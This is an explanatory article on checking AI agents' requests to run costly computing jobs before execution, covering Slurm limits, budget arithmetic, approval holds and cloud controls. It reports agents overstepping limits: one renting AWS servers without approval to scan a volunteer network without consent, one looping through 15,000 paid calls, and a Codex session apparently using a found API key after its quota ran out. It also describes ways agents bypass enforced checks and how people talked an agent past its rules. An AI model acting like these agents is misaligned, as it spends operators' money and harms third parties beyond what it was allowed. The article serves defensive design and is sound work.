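# Checking an AI agent's request to run a costly computing job before it runs

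## What a job request contains and what can be checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action and ordinary software carries it out. Some agents now rent cloud servers, submit work to university clusters or send circuits to quantum processors. Any of these jobs can cost money, occupy machines that other people want, or reach systems that belong to someone else. In a pre-execution check, code or a person reviews the agent's request and allows, holds or denies it before anything runs.

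Computing centres limited jobs long before agents existed, because people also request more than their share. But an agent may submit a command that nobody has read, and if the job fails, the agent can edit the script and resubmit it almost at once.

### From proposal to bill

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to train a model on the department's cluster. The language model writes a training script and proposes a command to submit it, but the command has not yet run. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, explains that the model cannot act on the machine directly and must request a tool to do so. *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) describes a research agent built the same way. Its model runs at a remote provider and has no credentials for the cluster, so tools on the researcher's side submit the jobs. The pre-execution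 check should run after the model proposes a command and before a tool executes it.

If the check allows the request, the tool passes it to a scheduler, the software that queues jobs on a shared cluster and assigns them machines. The submission command for Slurm, a common scheduler, returns as soon as Slurm has received the script and given the job a number, according to the *sbatch* manual page from SchedMD, Slurm's developer. The job may then wait in the queue for some time. At NREL, a US energy laboratory, a job's place in the queue depends on its priority and how many other jobs are waiting.

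A job can change while it waits in the queue. Slurm copies the batch script at submission but leaves the user's other files where they are. If the script runs a second file, such as train.py, the job reads that file when it starts, including any changes the agent has made since submission. The account charged for the job can also change after submission. If a check covered only the original command, the job that runs may differ from the one that was approved.

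The bill arrives last, sometimes well after the job has finished. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updates its billing data at least once a day, and its budget alerts follow the same schedule. AWS warns customers that their costs can pass the alert threshold before they are notified. An alert only reports spending, while a hard cap blocks further spending once the total reaches a limit, so a hard cap has to use data that is available sooner than the bill.

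### The fields and the five questions

A job request is the agent's proposal to run a given program, on a given machine, with given resources, at someone's expense. The fields look like this in a Slurm request:

| Field | In a Slurm request | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact (the thing to execute, with its inputs) | Batch script, its arguments, sometimes a container | The script loads other files later |
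| Target | Cluster and partition (a named group of machines) | The request names several clusters |
| Resources | GPUs, nodes, time limit | A value is missing, or one command starts many jobs |
| Paying account | Account name | Someone changes it after submission |
| Cost estimate | None: the checker works it out | Without a time limit there is nothing to multiply |
| Requester | ID of the submitting user | Researcher and agent share one ID |

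A user can list several clusters in one command, and Slurm then sends the job to whichever has the earliest expected start time, so the final target is unknown when the agent makes the request. A job array repeats one job under many index numbers, which can make a one-line request expensive. The range 0-15, for example, means sixteen jobs. If a checker reads the request before Slurm fills in its defaults, any values the user left out will be missing. SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* includes a sample plugin that makes users state a time limit, and any site that wants to estimate costs beforehand needs a similar rule.

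A checker can put five questions to these fields.

- Artifact identity: is the program that will run the same one that somebody examined? A digest, a short value computed from a file's bytes, can settle this for a file.
- Provenance: who or what supplied the artifact and each field? The researcher may have chosen the paying account, or the agent may have copied it from an old script.
- Policy: do the rules of the site and the project let this requester run this kind of job?
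- Budget: does enough money or machine time remain, counting what earlier jobs have used?
- Target: which machine, account, queue or outside system will the job use or affect, and has its owner agreed?

Passing one check does not make up for failing another. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a runtime for long-lived agents, makes this an explicit rule. An operation goes ahead only if the process has a valid identity, holds a permission for that resource, stays under the ceiling for its current task, satisfies policy or has a person's approval, fits the budget, and goes through an operation that the runtime controls. Human approval cannot replace a missing permission, and a budget "does not authorize the operation it measures". For example, an agent with ten spare GPU-hours in its project account would still need permission to mine cryptocurrency with them. In tests that Zhang wrote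 for this system, the runtime let through no unauthorized effects and made no false denials, each out of 119. However, those tests do not estimate how often the rule would wrongly stop a working researcher.

### Allow, hold, deny

Most designs can allow a request, deny it, or hold it until a person approves or refuses it. The outcomes are called allow, deny and ask in Claude Code, and allow, deny and prompt in the runtime for tool-using agents that *Agentao* (2026) describes. A hold suits requests that are unusual but not forbidden. For instance, Liu and colleagues' checker held a request for 10.0 node-hours because it automatically approves requests only up to 8.0 node-hours.

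When several rules match a request, their order matters. Anthropic's Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A deny rule covering all commands for Amazon's cloud therefore also blocks a harmless command that lists files, even if a narrower rule allows it. This order tends to block too much, which is probably better than blocking too little when money is at stake.

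A hold requires more of the system than the other two outcomes, because the system must notify someone and have a plan for when nobody answers. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) specifies that approval continues the operation, refusal ends it, and a timeout either ends it or leaves it on hold, as the organization chooses. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) adds that the system should save the complete request and resume from that copy after approval, so that no parameter changes between the person's review and the execution. The agent can do other work in the meantime. Other jobs may spend the budget while a request is on hold, so the system needs to check the budget again before releasing the request.

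*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) specifies a check called the Open Agent Passport, which denies a call whenever the checking service is unavailable. Its third outcome, escalation to a person, is in the specification but not yet in the reference implementation. Agents4Science's *Governed Tool Use Agent*, a small demonstration program, does hold a request to delete data as pending. However, it also lists a tool for granting approvals that needs no approval itself, so an agent with access to that tool could approve its own pending requests.

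Slurm keeps a job that breaks certain limits in the queue until it fits, or rejects it at submission if the administrators have chosen that setting. Both outcomes are automatic, so a job waiting in this way is not on hold for a person's decision.

### Twelve GPU-hours against two limits

The agent's training script asks for 4 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training, for 3 hours:

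4 GPUs × 3 hours = 12 GPU-hours

The site lets no single job use more than 15 GPU-hours. Twelve is below fifteen, so the request passes this per-job limit. But the project has an allowance of 20 GPU-hours and its earlier jobs have used 10:

10 used + 12 requested = 22 GPU-hours, against an allowance of 20

The request passes the per-job limit but exceeds the cumulative limit by 2 GPU-hours, so a site that checked only the per-job limit would let the project exceed its total allowance. This would happen repeatedly with an agent that fixes and resubmits failing jobs. Ten attempts of this size would each pass the per-job limit, and together they can use 120 GPU-hours. The agent can't solve the problem just by requesting less time. Four GPUs for two and a half hours fit the remaining 10 GPU-hours exactly, but if the training needs three hours, Slurm will stop it before it finishes.

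SchedMD's *Resource Limits* describes a Slurm setting for each limit, counted in minutes of a resource. Here the per-job limit would be 900 GPU-minutes, and the allowance, which covers past, present and future jobs together, would be 1,200. Whether the 12 GPU-hour job starts depends on an option called "safe". Without it, Slurm starts a job as long as recorded use is below the allowance, so it would start this one with 600 GPU-minutes already used. The four GPUs would use the remaining 600 in two and a half hours. Slurm would then kill the job half an hour before it finished, along with any other running jobs in the group that use GPUs. The project would have used its whole allowance and might have no trained model. With "safe" on, Slurm starts the job only if it can run to completion within the limit.

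Slurm reduces recorded use over time unless administrators turn this off for a class of jobs. After one half-life, the 10 GPU-hours already used count as 5, so the same request fits, bringing the total to 17 of the 20 allowed. This is a sensible way to share a machine, but a site that pays a cloud provider needs a total that only goes up until the budget period ends, because the money it has spent does not decay.

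Research systems often check the cost of each job but not the cumulative cost. The checker of Liu and colleagues compares each request with a threshold but does not yet add requests together. Uchibeke shows an agent's credential with limits of $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per day, but the sample refund policy tests the amount only against the per-transaction limit. Enforcing a daily limit requires a record of the day's earlier payments. The Agents4Science program keeps such a record and refuses a $10 simulation once the agent has spent $92 of $100. Two requests that arrive together may still each pass against the same unspent balance. A reservation, which sets the money aside before the job starts, prevents this.

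### Instructions, enforced checks and ways around them

The researcher could write "never submit a job above 15 GPU-hours" into the agent's instructions, which would be an advisory check. The model will probably comply, but nothing stops the command if the model miscounts, loses track of the rule in a long session, or follows contrary text that somebody planted in a log file. An enforced check is code outside the model that compares the requested GPU-hours with the limit and blocks any request that exceeds it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Code program enforces permission rules, while written instructions only shape what the model tries to do.

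Uchibeke, whose company develops the Open Agent Passport, offered a $5,000 bounty to people who tried to talk an agent into actions it should have refused. Under a permissive policy, they succeeded against the model 74.6 percent of the time, which is some evidence against relying on the model's judgement. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. That group faced stricter rules as well as a persuadable model, so the difference in results does not measure the effect of enforcement alone.

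An enforced check binds only the requests that pass through it. If the agent also has a command line and the researcher's login, it can bypass the checker by running sbatch. It could do this without any ill intent, because sbatch is the normal way to submit a job. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own checker has this limit. Blocking the command by name only partly helps. Anthropic warns that such a rule does not catch the same program when the agent calls it by its full path or from inside another shell. The University of Vermont describes a similar gap in file access, where "a control that covers one path does not automatically cover the other."

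Slurm can check a job request in two places. The first is on the user's side, inside the submission command. A check there has access to all the options and has time for slow work such as looking up a quota, but SchedMD's *cli_filter Plugin API* warns against relying on it for security, because a user can switch it off by supplying a different configuration file. The second is inside Slurm's central controller, where a check covers every submission, whichever command the user chose. SchedMD says this check should be fast, because the controller holds internal locks while the script runs and most other work has to wait. That makes the controller a bad place to fetch a price or wait for a person. SchedMD recommends backing the user-side check with one in the controller.

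Even the Slurm controller can check only jobs submitted to its own cluster. An agent that also has a key to a cloud account can rent a GPU there without going through Slurm. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can access from when it must ask permission, and the permission rules depend on the access limits. The most reliable arrangement is for the checker alone, on the agent's side, to hold the credentials for the paid machine.

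### Trial runs and real submissions

A trial run on the researcher's own computer needs much lighter checks than a submission to shared, paid hardware. The trial adds no charge and delays nobody else's jobs, and if the agent has only a scratch folder and no network, the worst likely result is a wasted afternoon. The check should mostly cover which files and connections the program can reach. A submission uses up an allowance or runs up a bill, and it delays other people's jobs even if it fails in its first minute. It may also overwrite shared data or send traffic to a stranger's server, and cancelling the job afterwards reverses neither. All five questions therefore need answers before a submission. A trial can supply some of them, since a short run gives a measured speed from which to estimate the cost of the full one. Slurm also has an intermediate step, the --test-only option, which validates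 the batch script and estimates when the job would start without submitting it, according to the user documentation of CSUC, a university computing consortium in Catalonia. It doesn't check whether the program is the right one or whether anybody agreed to pay for it.

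## An agent that rented five cloud servers to scan a hobby network

In May 2026 an AI agent rented large servers from AWS to scan DN42, a private network that volunteers run as a hobby. The person who ran the agent stopped it after about a day and reported a bill of $6,531.30. None of the published accounts mentions any check on the servers before the agent launched them.

DN42 members link their machines, mostly small rented servers, and practise with the routing and naming systems that the public internet uses. To join, a newcomer reads a registration guide and files a pull request, a proposed change to shared files that a maintainer has to accept. The main account of the incident is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, posted on 13 May 2026 by Lan Tian, a member of the network.

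### From a registration request to a shutdown

On 9 May an account called JertLinc3522 posted a request on DN42's code site. It introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user wanted it to join and "create an index of the network". Its instructions barred it from writing code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to create its registry entries. It also said it had a deadline the following week, when its AWS key would expire. Members told it to read the guide and closed the request. When the agent replied that it needed its user's explicit permission to write code, they told it to ask for that permission.

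The operator agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post that quotes Lan Tian's post at length. Later that day the agent filed a pull request with a plan to scan all of fd00::/8, a huge block of private internet addresses, every hour. Five AWS m8g.12xlarge servers would send the traffic at a combined 100 gigabits per second (Gbps). Each has 48 virtual processors and a 22.5 Gbps connection, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). The plan also included load balancers, which spread traffic over several servers, and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand.

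The agent rented the servers without waiting for an answer. It reminded the maintainers several times that the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour".

The agent stopped once to ask its operator for permission, to edit a text file in a volunteer registry. Its AWS key had full access, InfoQ reports, and the agent could launch any server without asking.

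The servers ran up charges throughout the agent's exchanges with the network's maintainers and members. The maintainers questioned the plan's arithmetic, bandwidth and hourly schedule, and the agent revised parts of it. Meanwhile, other members agreed in the network's chat channel to waste the agent's time and money. One sent it to a page of machine-generated nonsense, and the agent replied that the page held only random words. Members also asked for a way to opt out of the scan, and the agent ended up building a website that listed their "Network Color and Happiness Level".

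After about 24 hours, the operator wrote on the pull request that the agent had cost too much and that charges were arriving on the card. The operator still wanted the maintainers to accept the request, and promised a smaller agent with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. DN42's mailing list then received an email with the bill, $6,531.30, and a request for donations in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Members refused to donate. The operator later said that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894.

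### Who vouches for which facts

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, looked for the original records and found that the agent's first request and the donation email were either behind a sign-in or missing from the public archive. This account therefore relies on Lan Tian for the agent's messages, its plan and the order of events. Lan Tian edited the chat logs for formatting and grouped related messages. The account relies on the operator's statements, which Lan Tian passed on, for the size of the bill, the reduction and the cause of the overspending.

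The operator's figures deserve some caution, since they first appeared in a request for money. One member suspected a scam from the beginning, partly because the first message did not read like an agent's. Kelly notices that Lan Tian's post gives the bill as $6,531.30 in one place and $6,531.10 in another, which looks like a typo. InfoQ and the blog post repeat the larger figure, but both take it from Lan Tian, and the blog's author says nobody there verified the bill.

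### Working out the bill

Five servers running for a day make 120 server-hours. If they accounted for the whole bill, each would have cost this much:

$6,531.30 ÷ 120 server-hours = $54.43 per hour

General-purpose servers of this size rent for a few dollars an hour. The exact price depends on the region, which Lan Tian's post does not name, though members guessed Singapore. The table below assumes $2.50 an hour. For data leaving AWS, it uses an old price from apenwarr's blog post *1 Gbps, fully saturated, is 324,000 Gbytes per month* (2013), which put a month of such traffic at $22,373.57. That is about $0.069 per gigabyte (GB), which is accurate enough to show the scale.

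| What runs | Quantity | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five servers for a day | 120 server-hours | $300 |
| Thirty servers for a day | 720 server-hours | $1,800 |
| The planned scan for one hour, at 100 Gbps | 45,000 GB | $3,100 |
| The same scan for one hour, at 56 Gbps | 25,300 GB | $1,750 |
| A full day of scanning at 56 Gbps | 607,500 GB | $42,000 |
| Bill the operator reported | | $6,531.30 |

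A checker that multiplied the hourly price of five servers by 24 would have estimated about $300, less than 5 percent of the reported bill. Even at $10 an hour per server, the estimate would have been $1,200.

The operator says the rest came from the agent repeatedly deploying the same CloudFormation template. A template is a file that lists cloud resources, and AWS creates everything on the list together. Deploying it again as a new set would add another five servers, along with more load balancers and Lambda functions. A member of DN42 later complained about agents "spinning up 30 aws servers", which would mean six copies if the member meant it literally. At the assumed price, thirty servers running all day would cost only $1,800. Reaching $6,531.30 would take about 109 servers, or roughly 22 copies of the template. Either the agent made far more than six copies, or other charges made up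 a large part of the bill. The published accounts include no itemised invoice or count of the deployments, so the split between server costs and other charges is unknown.

Data transfer could have cost much more than the servers. AWS charges for data sent to the public internet, which is the largest transfer cost for most customers, according to Security Boulevard's *AWS Data Transfer Costs* (2026). The scan would have incurred this charge because DN42 members connect to each other through encrypted tunnels over the internet. At the planned 100 Gbps, the servers would have sent 12.5 GB per second, and an hour of this would have cost about ten times as much as renting all five servers for a day.

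The servers could not have sent that much. AWS limits servers with more than 32 virtual processors to half their bandwidth for traffic through an internet gateway, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance network bandwidth*. Five servers rated at 22.5 Gbps each would therefore have reached about 56 Gbps together. A day at that rate would still have cost around $42,000.

The reported bill is far too small for a day of scanning at full speed, and the maintainers had not accepted the pull request when the operator stopped the agent, so the scan probably never ran as planned. The bill probably still includes some transfer charges. Lan Tian's post has a section headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (egress is data leaving the provider's network), so members may have added to the bill on purpose. If the scan had run as planned, the operator might have owed several times as much.

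A useful cost estimate would have needed the price of everything in the template, the expected traffic and an end time. The plan had no end time, because hourly scans can continue indefinitely. The AWS key was due to expire within about a week, but an expired key only blocks new commands, and servers already running continue to cost money. The checker would also have had to count deployments, which it could have done with a reservation for each one. Every copy came from the same template, so an approval tied only to the file's digest would have let them all through.

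### Why the scan needed the network's consent

Even if the operator had set aside $50,000 for the scan, a checker should have denied it, because it would have sent traffic to machines belonging to DN42's members, who hadn't agreed to it.

DN42 allows scanning. Port scans, which check what services a machine offers, are fairly common there, and many members don't object, according to Lan Tian's post. A scan from outside can show a member that a firewall is set up wrongly. By custom, people announce a scan on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep the traffic at a reasonable rate. dn42's *Policies* lists the first two as rules of politeness and states that the network can't enforce them by technical means. The current page dates from June, after the incident, but Lan Tian's post of 13 May already refers to both as part of DN42's policies. A check on the agent's side would therefore have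 had to enforce these rules.

The agent described its plan in a pull request, and the network's members had to ask it for a way to opt out. Researchers who scan the public internet usually provide one before they start. The Technical University of Munich, for example, publishes the addresses of its scanning machines so that anybody can block them, and excludes any network whose owner asks by email, according to the university's *Internet-wide scans*.

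The planned traffic was also far more than the network could carry. Members' connections ranged from 100 Mbps to 1 Gbps, so the planned 100 Gbps would have filled a hundred of the fastest ones. The agent's traffic could enter DN42 only through members who agreed to connect to it. If ten members had connected at 1 Gbps each, the scan would have filled all ten connections and left 90 percent of the planned bandwidth unused. The agent nevertheless told the maintainers that the scan would be unobtrusive because its powerful servers would finish each scan quickly.

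No scan of that block could finish quickly. It contains 2^120 addresses, about 10^36. Even a single standard subnet (one local network's share of the addresses) has 2^64 of them. If each test message takes 100 bytes, 100 Gbps carries 125 million messages a second:

2^64 addresses ÷ 125 million per second ≈ 1.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 4,700 years

One member in the chat roughly estimated that scanning the whole block would take about a thousand years. An hourly scan was impossible, and more servers would not have helped. The sensible method is to look up which networks exist and scan only those. On the first day, one member asked whether public registry tools and routing records already listed them. InfoQ reports that members thought a $5-a-month server could do the whole job. A short trial on the operator's own network, measuring how many addresses the program could test per second, would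 have exposed the problem at almost no cost.

Checking a target's consent before launch is not technically hard. A checker can keep a list of outside networks whose owners have agreed and hold any request that targets a network not on the list. In this case, an accepted pull request and an announcement on the mailing list would have shown consent, but the agent had neither. Checking first would also have saved most of the money, because the agent was paying for servers while it waited for permission to use them.

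The operator's proposed fix dealt with only part of this. A restricted AWS key would have limited the spending, but a scan at 100 Mbps could still fill the connections of the members with the slowest links. The operator also mentioned no announcement or opt-out. Kelly found no sign that the operator put these limits in place. InfoQ reports that DN42 banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people can take part, so a checker today would have to deny any agent's request to join.

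### Limits that can refuse a launch

AWS has several controls that could have blocked the agent's request for the servers. Kelly summarises two from AWS's documentation. A service control policy limits what users in an organization's accounts may do, whatever their individual permissions allow. Service Quotas limits how much of a resource an account may have. AWS applies both when it receives a request, without waiting for billing data.

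Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant whom InfoQ quotes, recommends using service control policies to block expensive server types in the accounts that agents use. A hobbyist with a single account could put a similar rule on the agent's key. Such a rule would have blocked the first m8g.12xlarge, and the agent would have had to choose a smaller server or ask its operator.

A rule about server types limits how large each server is but not how many the agent can rent. An agent that deploys the same template repeatedly could still run up a large bill with small servers, so a quota on total virtual processors is a better control for this. Each m8g.12xlarge server has 48 virtual processors, so a quota of 240 would have allowed the first deployment of five servers and refused the second, and a quota of 32 would have refused even one server.

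An agent can run up a large data transfer bill without breaking a rule on server types or a quota on processors. AWS allows servers with fewer than 32 virtual processors up to 5 Gbps through an internet gateway. One small server sending at that rate all day would transfer 54,000 GB and cost about $3,700 at apenwarr's old price. Neither limit requires the consent of the target's owner, so a $5 server could still run an unwelcome scan.

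Permission rules also have to cover services other than servers. InfoQ describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its keys and ran up $14,000 in one day by calling AI models through AWS's Bedrock service. The agency had meant to use only one cheap model, but its keys gave access to all of them. A rule permitting only that model would have prevented most of the loss.

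Kelly argues that these limits also cannot track how much a particular run has already spent, or hold an unusual request for a person to review. Waxell addresses this with a gateway that checks each of the agent's tool calls before passing it on. Kelly, who is selling this product, acknowledges two weaknesses. An agent that still has its own AWS key can bypass the gateway, and Waxell's budget policy counts spending on language models, not cloud bills, so it would have missed the five servers. A gateway rule that held every server launch for approval would have caught them without cost data.

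The blog post's first recommendation, a dollar cap in a coding agent's settings, has a similar gap. A cap that counts only the agent's model calls would not have counted any of the AWS bill.

### Alerts and actions after launch

The earliest warning after a launch comes from CloudTrail, AWS's log of the commands sent to an account. InfoQ reports that CloudTrail records a server launch within minutes, and Schmidt recommends an alert for launches of large servers. If the operator's spending was spread evenly over the day, it came to about $272 an hour. At that rate, an alert ten minutes after the launch would have arrived when the bill was around $45, although somebody would still have had to read it and shut the servers down.

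Budget alerts are much slower. According to the AWS documentation that Kelly quotes, AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. At $272 an hour, the operator would have spent $2,200 to $3,300 between updates.

AWS can also act automatically when spending passes a threshold, using a budget action that, for example, applies a policy to stop the account from creating anything new. That would have prevented further copies of the template, but the servers already running would have continued to cost money, and the action depends on the same delayed data as the alerts. AWS's *Amazon Cost Anomaly Detection* describes another service that looks for unusual spending and sends alerts individually or in a daily or weekly summary, but this service also works only after the money has been spent.

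InfoQ concludes that the operator learned of the spending from the credit card, not from AWS. But Kelly points out that nobody has established whether the operator had set up any alerts. The incident therefore doesn't show how well AWS's alerts work, and the evidence against relying on them is AWS's own description of the delays.

Some institutions set up spending alerts for their users and help recover the money when the alerts come too late. New AWS accounts at the University of Illinois start with a monthly budget of $500 and send an email when spending reaches 80 percent of it, according to the university's *Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cost Control Best Practices*. The DN42 agent would have passed that $400 threshold in about an hour and a half, probably long before the billing data showed it. The university's cloud team also works with AWS to get refunds for cost overruns. A refund could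 recover much of the money, as one reportedly did for the DN42 operator, but it would not help people whose connections a scan had already filled.

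## Paid calls and computing time that no limit stopped

The DN42 agent cost its operator about $272 an hour. An accounting agent at a financial company cost about $800 a minute, and nobody had attacked it.

### Fifteen thousand calls in under an hour

An AI agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests from one program to another) in less than an hour, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The loop caused about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security-investigation business, based on its own field work.

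Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives more detail and attributes it to the same report. The company wanted the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and had given it direct read and write access to the billing databases. The agent found a corrupted empty value and called a tool to format the record. The tool failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record. Churchill runs a firm that builds and operates agents and had no part in the investigation, so these details are second-hand.

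The two totals give an average price and a spending rate:

$50,000 ÷ 15,000 calls = $3.33 per call

$50,000 ÷ 60 minutes = $833 per minute

The agent made more than 15,000 calls, so the average price per call was probably a little below $3.33. The loop lasted less than an hour, so on average the agent made at least 250 calls a minute and the company lost at least about $830 a minute.

A limit of $5 per call would have allowed every call at that price. The problem was the number of calls rather than the price of each. Like a per-job limit on a cluster, a $5 limit ignores the running total, so 15,000 calls could have cost $75,000 without exceeding it. Only the totals are public, so some calls may have cost more than $5, but blocking those would have reduced the bill without stopping the loop. A limit of $3 would have blocked the average call, but also the same call in normal work, when the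 agent needs to make it only once.

Per-call limits also miss calls that gradually become more expensive. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes a description of this problem from the 2026 list of language-model application risks by OWASP, a software-security foundation. An agent processes its whole history again at each turn, so the cost of a turn can rise from about $0.001 on the first to about $0.50 on the hundredth. If the cost rises steadily, the hundred turns come to about $25, and a limit of $1 per turn blocks none of them. Many such sessions can cost hundreds of dollars.

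A spending limit would have done little to protect the company's live transactions, because a loop that can write to a billing database may damage records in its first few seconds, when it has spent almost nothing. Churchill argues that the agent needed only to read the ledger and propose corrections, which a person or a second check could then apply.

### How far spending runs past a limit

Suppose the company had set a limit of $1,000 on the agent's total spending. The agent would have reached it in 72 seconds. But a control can act only on charges it knows about, and it learns of them late. The provider has to record the call, the control has to read that record, and the order to stop has to take effect. The agent continues to spend during this delay, so:

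overshoot ≥ spending rate × delay

The overshoot is the amount spent beyond the limit, and the rate is the lowest spending rate during the delay. The true overshoot can be larger because spending may speed up, as in OWASP's example, and because the provider may still charge for calls under way when the order arrived.

With a one-minute delay, the accounting agent would have spent about $1,833, which is $833 over the limit. At the same rate, a one-hour delay would have allowed it to overspend by $50,000, but the real loop lasted less than an hour, so it would have ended before the control acted. An AWS budget alert would probably have come even later.

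Lowering the limit hardly helps, because the overshoot doesn't depend on it. With a limit of $100 and a one-minute delay, the agent would still have spent $933. To keep the overshoot below $100, the company would have needed to count the charges and stop the agent within about seven seconds.

The relation also holds when a thief does the spending. A criminal with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). An intruder used a key belonging to METR, an AI research organization, for about three weeks. METR estimated that the credits consumed were worth about $600,000, as Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports. No agent of the victims requested this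 spending, but the two cases show how much the rate can vary:

| Case | Total | Duration | Overshoot with a one-minute delay | Overshoot with a one-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | $50,000 | Under 1 hour | $833 | $50,000 |
| Stolen keys | Nearly $1 million | Under 8 hours | About $2,080 | About $125,000 |
| METR's key | $600,000 | About 3 weeks | About $20 | About $1,200 |

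The intruder at METR spent money about a fortieth as fast as the accounting agent but cost twelve times as much, because the spending continued for three weeks. A cap with a one-hour delay would have worked well against the intruder but would have been useless against the accounting agent, so whoever chooses a control needs to know how fast the agent could spend if something went wrong.

A company can reduce either the rate or the delay. A cap of 10 calls a minute would have limited the accounting agent's spending to about $33 a minute, and even a one-hour delay would then have cost only $2,000. But a cap also slows legitimate work. At one call per record, the agent would need an hour to correct 600 records.

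The checker can reduce the delay by counting the calls itself and multiplying by a known price instead of waiting for the bill. Churchill recommends checking a total budget and a call rate before each paid call, giving the example of a loop that stops at call 200. The accounting agent would have reached call 200 in about 48 seconds and spent about $670.

The checker also has to count calls that are still under way, which it misses if it adds each call to the total only when the call finishes. At 250 calls a minute, and assuming each takes 30 seconds, about 125 calls would be under way at any moment, worth roughly $420. The checker can include these calls by reserving the cost of each one before it starts.

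There is little evidence that such limits work. Forcepoint, a security company, simulated a research agent that reads a source designed to suggest more and more topics. SC Media reports that the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10 without limits, and one call at a cost of $0.02 with them. Forcepoint chose both the price and the 500-call ceiling for the demonstration. The protected agent had three controls at once (a call budget, a limit on how deeply tasks could branch and an automatic stop), so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. An agent that stops after one call has done almost no research, so a useful test would measure how often the same limits interrupt an ordinary task.

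### From a subscription to a metered account

A limit on one account doesn't stop an agent from charging another. A user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, dev112, reported such a case from July 2026 in a post on OpenAI's forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026). This is one user's report, though it quotes the session's transcript and a billing export. OpenAI's staff replied that they were reviewing the case but closed the thread without giving any findings.

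The user had divided a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions, which ran on a ChatGPT subscription that covers use up to a limit. The user told each session to keep working until its batch was complete and not to use the ChatGPT website. The instructions did not mention OpenAI's metered API, which charges for every token (a small unit of text or other data that a model processes), because the user had no plan to use it and did not think to forbid it.

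One session reached its subscription limit. According to the user, it then wrote several programs that called the metered API with a key from the settings file of the user's application. On 19 July these programs made 1,917 requests, which used 62.2 million tokens and cost about $453. That averages about $0.24 per request, so a $5 limit per call would not have stopped these requests either.

The total cost was higher than $453 because the programs also called Google's Gemini models. The user can't say how much of the Gemini bill came from the agent, because the application uses the same key for its normal work. A hard cap at OpenAI alone would have left the agent able to keep spending on Gemini.

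The order of events is less certain than the post suggests. The line numbers that dev112 cites place code for the first program at the very top of the session's transcript and the message about the subscription limit in its last few lines. The transcript may begin after an earlier limit was reached, or the session may have started using the metered API while it still had quota left. In the second case, a control that acted only when the subscription ran out would have acted too late.

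Codex logs the requests it sends, but none of the metered calls appeared in that log because a separate program sent them. Codex had run a single command that started a Python script as a child process, and the script read the key and called the API directly. The user discovered the charges on the billing dashboard. Request logging for the API account was off at the time, so the user had no record of the individual calls there either.

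A checker that reads only the agent's commands would miss the charges for the same reason. A command to run a Python file doesn't show the price or which account will pay. The checker could search the file for code that uses a key, but a program can load its key from elsewhere or call a second program. Keeping the key away from the agent is more reliable. dev112 first wrote that the file holding the key was in the session's working folder, then corrected the location to the project's main folder, several levels up. Starting the agent in a subfolder had therefore not protected the key.

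One participant in the thread recommended running the agent under its own user account on the computer. File permissions can then stop the agent, and normally any program it starts, from reading the key. The user has also added a rule to every task forbidding paid services and requiring the agent to stop at a limit. The user believes this rule would have prevented the incident, and it might have, but it is only an advisory check.

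### A $600 limit and an $812 month

dev112 reports that the user's OpenAI account had an organization spend limit of $600 a month, with alerts at 80 and 100 percent, set before the incident. The July bill was $812.47, $212.47 over the limit. The user's screenshot of the settings was taken after the month had closed, so it can't confirm when the limit was set.

The user concludes that the limit behaved like an alert, but acknowledges not knowing how OpenAI implements it. The figures alone could also fit a hard cap that took effect several hours late. About $359 of the July bill came from days other than 19 July. If the user spent all of that before 19 July, the account passed $600 during the incident, and a delayed cap could explain the overshoot. If the user spent most of it afterwards, the account passed $600 during ordinary use and spending still continued, which a delay of a few hours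 would explain poorly. The daily totals would show which happened.

Automatic payments also helped the spending continue, charging the user's card three times during the incident to buy more credit, for a total of $329.25. A prepaid balance can serve as a hard cap because the API refuses calls once the credit runs out. Automatic recharging replaces that cap with whatever limit applies to the recharges, which for this user was another $600 a month.

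An alert helps only if it reaches somebody who can connect the charge with the agent. Jyotika Singh, a researcher at Forcepoint, points out in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high* that security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and finance teams rarely examine how an agent works. Forcepoint recommends separate budgets for each key, user and team. A separate key for the agent would also have let the Codex user measure how much of the Gemini bill came from the agent.

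People who rely on a provider's spending limit can test it by setting it to a few dollars on a spare project, making calls until the total passes it, and checking whether the provider refuses the next call. The test should make calls as fast as the agent could, because a limit that stops slow spending almost exactly at the set amount may still allow a large overshoot when spending is fast.

### Mining on GPUs the agent already held

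An agent can also waste money without starting a new job or making a paid call, by misusing machines it has already been given. *Let It Flow* (ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, 2025) reports such misuse. The team, which is affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, developed ROME, a language model trained to work as an agent.

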